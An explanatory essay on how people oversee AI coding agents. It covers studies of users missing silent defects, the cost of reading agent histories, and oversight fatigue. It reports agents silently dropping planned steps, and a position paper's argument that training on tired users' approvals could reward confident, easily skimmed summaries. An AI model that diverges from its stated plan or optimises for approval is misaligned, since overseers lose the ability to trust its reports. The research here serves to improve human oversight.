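### A coding test with hidden faults

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well before. Some did this on purpose, while others realized it only later, including one who became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several described approving commands and asking for fixes until the result seemed to work, without judging any of it.

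The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, a fault the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had no step-by-step history of the agent's actions, so the study shows how people check an agent's work but not how they read its history.

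One silent defect was in a function that totals each club member's charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero total.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%):

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone and missed the defect | 6 |
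| Made only generic further checks and missed it | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after testing a relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed it by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

More than half of the misses ended with a generic check, meaning one not aimed at any particular risk, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Participants recognized the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence that revealed it, so the hard part was thinking of the right test.

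Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory check, so most of them looked diligent. Yet in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The passing checks may have reassured them much as green check marks do. One participant said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

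People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person at different times, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't generally check more than others.

Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. People who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often than people who missed it, with 147 fixations a minute against 167. But the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, so gaze was not a reliable sign of careful checking. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish fixes from misses either.

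Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed it, compared with 43% when they didn't. The researchers think the pauses may reflect reading and reasoning. But part of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairs, and participants may have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent.

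After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of this gain. They made additional checks about as often as before but chose them better. Their confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure had a less certain effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people alert. That would explain a return to the 39% fixed before any visible failure, but not a drop to 9%. The 9% figure comes from only six people, although the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty.

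More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), while experience with agents made no difference. Detection depended heavily on the defect, with success ranging from 8% to 75% across the six tasks. The published results don't include how often people wrongly suspected correct code.

### What experienced developers check

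The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in mid-2025 did most of their checking after the agent had finished. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers. Most never actively followed the agent's reasoning, and in their reviews they used four rules of thumb:

| Rule of thumb | Evidence that it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent did what its plan said | In the sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, agents dropped 28% of planned steps on average |
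| Code that passes its tests is correct | Every silent defect in the test by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the checks |
| A quick look will reveal a problem | Users of the Magentic-UI history missed 11 of 24 wrong results, though they took about four minutes per judgment |
| In unfamiliar territory, trusting the agent is reasonable | Beginners fixed fewer than a third as many silent defects as advanced programmers |

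None of this evidence shows how often the rules fail in ordinary work. For instance, Dissanayake and colleagues designed their defects to pass the checks. Most code that passes good tests may be fine, and several of the developers said the second rule depends on the quality of the tests.

Developers read closely when a change went into a large existing system. One read and approved "every single line" because colleagues would rely on his understanding of the code when making decisions. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype or demonstration. The agent may change something else when it fixes a problem, so some developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

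Developers usually read the finished code this closely, but they turn to the history mainly when something looks wrong. Some became suspicious when a run was unusually long. One developer observed by Park and colleagues said of the agent's messages, "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't," and stopped the agent if something seemed badly off. Others left the agent alone and worked on something else or watched YouTube. Waiting until something looks wrong works for visible failures but not for a mistake like the one in Ana's ticket.

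### What a caught error has to be worth

Suppose a user can either accept a finished result or read the history first. Reading pays when

p × d × L > t

Here p is the chance that the result is wrong, d is the chance that reading reveals the error, L is the loss she avoids by catching it, and t is the reading time. Measuring both L and t in minutes of work is simplest.

In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people using the original history caught 13 of 24 wrong results and took 3.9 minutes per judgment. At those rates, if one run in ten is wrong, checking every run is worth the time only if each error caught avoids a loss of more than 3.9 / (0.1 × 13/24), or about 72 minutes. If one run in a hundred is wrong, the loss avoided must be more than about 12 hours.

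If Ana values her time at €30 an hour, 72 minutes are worth €36, slightly less than her €41 ticket. That comparison doesn't justify reading after the payment, because L is the loss she can still avoid and she can't get the €41 back. She could only avoid further losses, for example by changing the date in time instead of counting on a refund. The same four minutes would have been worth much more before she approved the payment. With code, a user who finds an error can often undo the change, but repairing the error still takes time, which also reduces what she saves.

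The formula also leaves out false alarms. People using the original history flagged two of 24 correct results as wrong. At these rates, if one run in ten is wrong, a hundred runs produce 7.5 false alarms and only 5.4 caught errors. If each false alarm leads to 20 minutes of needless checking, the loss avoided per caught error has to exceed about 100 minutes instead of 72.

People caught 13 of the 24 errors with the history, but the experiment had no group without it, so we can't attribute all 13 to the history. If they would have caught eight by glancing at the answer, the history added only five, and the threshold rises to about three hours.

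Reading has a benefit not counted above, which doesn't depend on finding an error. A user who reads several histories learns how often the agent goes wrong and on what kinds of task, and she can use this when she next delegates. Some of the Reddit developers in the study by Park and colleagues read code for a similar reason, to keep understanding a system they no longer write themselves.

The formula compares reading the record only with accepting the work unread. For a beginner with a 17% chance of catching an error, four minutes of reading would be worthwhile only if a missed error would set her back by nearly four hours or more. That doesn't mean accepting the work is safe. It may be better to ask someone who can judge it, or not to delegate the task.

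### Lowering the cost of checking

In an earlier paper on AI advice, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that overreliance is partly a strategic choice and not simply a bias. In their account, people weigh the effort and benefits of doing the task themselves, verifying the AI's answer or accepting it. Previous experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, and the researchers suspected this was because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the tasks.

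In one study, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes. On harder ones they reduced it, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

This helps explain why people skim agents' histories. In the comparison of three shorter designs, reviewing a run took about as long as participants thought the task would take, so they had little to gain by reading. The obvious remedy is to make checking quicker. Grunde-McLaughlin, a co-author of the maze study, later tried this with her redesigned history, which may have saved a little time. HANSEL clearly saved time, but neither design made people reliably more accurate. In the formula, the redesign cut t from 3.9 to 3.7 minutes and left d at 13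 in 24, which lowers the threshold from 72 minutes to 68.

Someone following a suggested route through a maze has all the evidence needed to see whether it reaches the exit, but someone checking an agent's work must first figure out what might be wrong. A display can reduce how much they have to read without helping them do that. The participants who only reran the supplied example wouldn't have found the missing refunds any sooner with a clearer view of the result.

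### Longer runs and longer histories

Most coding runs are still short, but the longest are quickly getting longer. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from the user's message until the agent stops, lasts about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which the agent worked for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Reading them at one line a second would take more than eight hours.

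A session contains several turns. The median session lasts 4.2 minutes and has 13 tool calls, according to *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a blog post by Vaughan (2026) that summarizes a paper on 13.5 million sessions. The average is 62.6 minutes and 44 calls, because a few sessions are very long. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded about 430,000 calls in 4,300 sessions of their own Claude Code and Codex use, or roughly 100 per session.

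The next table applies the formula to Vaughan's figures. It assumes that a reader needs ten seconds per call and still catches 13 of every 24 errors. The third column keeps the error rate at one run in ten. The last column assumes that each call has a 1 in 500 chance of spoiling the result, so longer runs go wrong more often.

| Session | Reading time | Loss needed, 10% of runs wrong | Loss needed, 1 in 500 calls wrong |
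|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 13 calls | 2 min | 40 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Average, 44 calls | 7 min | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 40 min |
| Longest tenth, 111 calls or more | 19 min or more | 5 h 45 min or more | 2 h 50 min or more |

If the error rate is the same for all runs, longer histories are harder to justify reading. If errors accumulate with each step, the threshold hardly changes, but more work is at stake. The second assumption seems closer to how agents fail, and it implies that reading is most worthwhile on the long runs that people are least likely to read. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of a sample of Codex users had delegated work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Losing that much work would exceed every threshold in the table.

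Readers probably catch fewer errors in long histories than in short ones. The language models that Sun and colleagues tested found the relevant evidence less often in longer sessions, and people may also tire.

### Skimming as a choice and as a lapse

Dhanorkar and Passi defend the developers' rules of thumb as "necessary adaptations" to agents that produce more than anyone can read. The formula partly supports this view. If an agent is wrong once in a hundred runs and an error takes an hour to fix, a user who reads every history spends more time reading than she saves. Skipping the history can be a good choice even if she occasionally accepts a bad result.

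But to choose well, she needs to know roughly how often the AI makes errors, how likely she is to catch one, and how much harm an error would do. People seem to misjudge at least the first two. They learn the error rate only from the errors they notice. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who checked the AI's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. And people who missed silent defects were nearly as confident as people who fixed them, so they couldn't rely on their confidence to decide when to look again.

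Some people don't notice that they have made a choice. Another interviewee said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

The generic check is the least defensible habit. It takes time and seldom finds anything, yet it can leave the user believing that she has checked the work. Accepting the work unread takes no time and doesn't create that belief. A check aimed at one requirement is often better than either. Ana could open the ticket and look for the word "refundable" in half a minute. If the agent made an error one time in ten, this check would save time on average even if it caught only a third of the errors, as long as each missed error would take up more than 15 minutes.

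### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that is less optimistic about such shortcuts. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because an agent produces more than its user can follow, repeated approvals dull her attention, and she gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge. She is then poorly prepared to notice when the agent makes a serious mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

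The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on users' reactions, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken users' checking further. The paper gives an argument for this loop but no measurements of it. Its evidence of declining skills comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own reports. It doesn't track whether people who oversee agents get worse at it over months.

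The proposed remedies are for agent developers and employers. Developers could add deliberate friction, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or by asking them what assumption their approval rests on. They could also have users review a whole unit of work at once instead of interrupting them at every step. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make sure nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving.

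Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which friction that forced people to think before accepting AI advice made them reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. People also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Adding friction to every run would increase reading time even when little is at stake, so it makes more sense for expensive or irreversible work.

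The paper also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. An employer could then use its own staff's detection rate on its own kind of work instead of the borrowed figure of 13 in 24. Telling reviewers what they missed might also help, as it seemed to between the two rounds of the coding test. The paper warns that other ways of monitoring reviewers, such as comparing how long they take with how often they approve, are workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change how they work just to score well.

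The paper considers an objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorize as they happen. This answer applies better to live approvals than to finished runs, which a user can read at her own pace.
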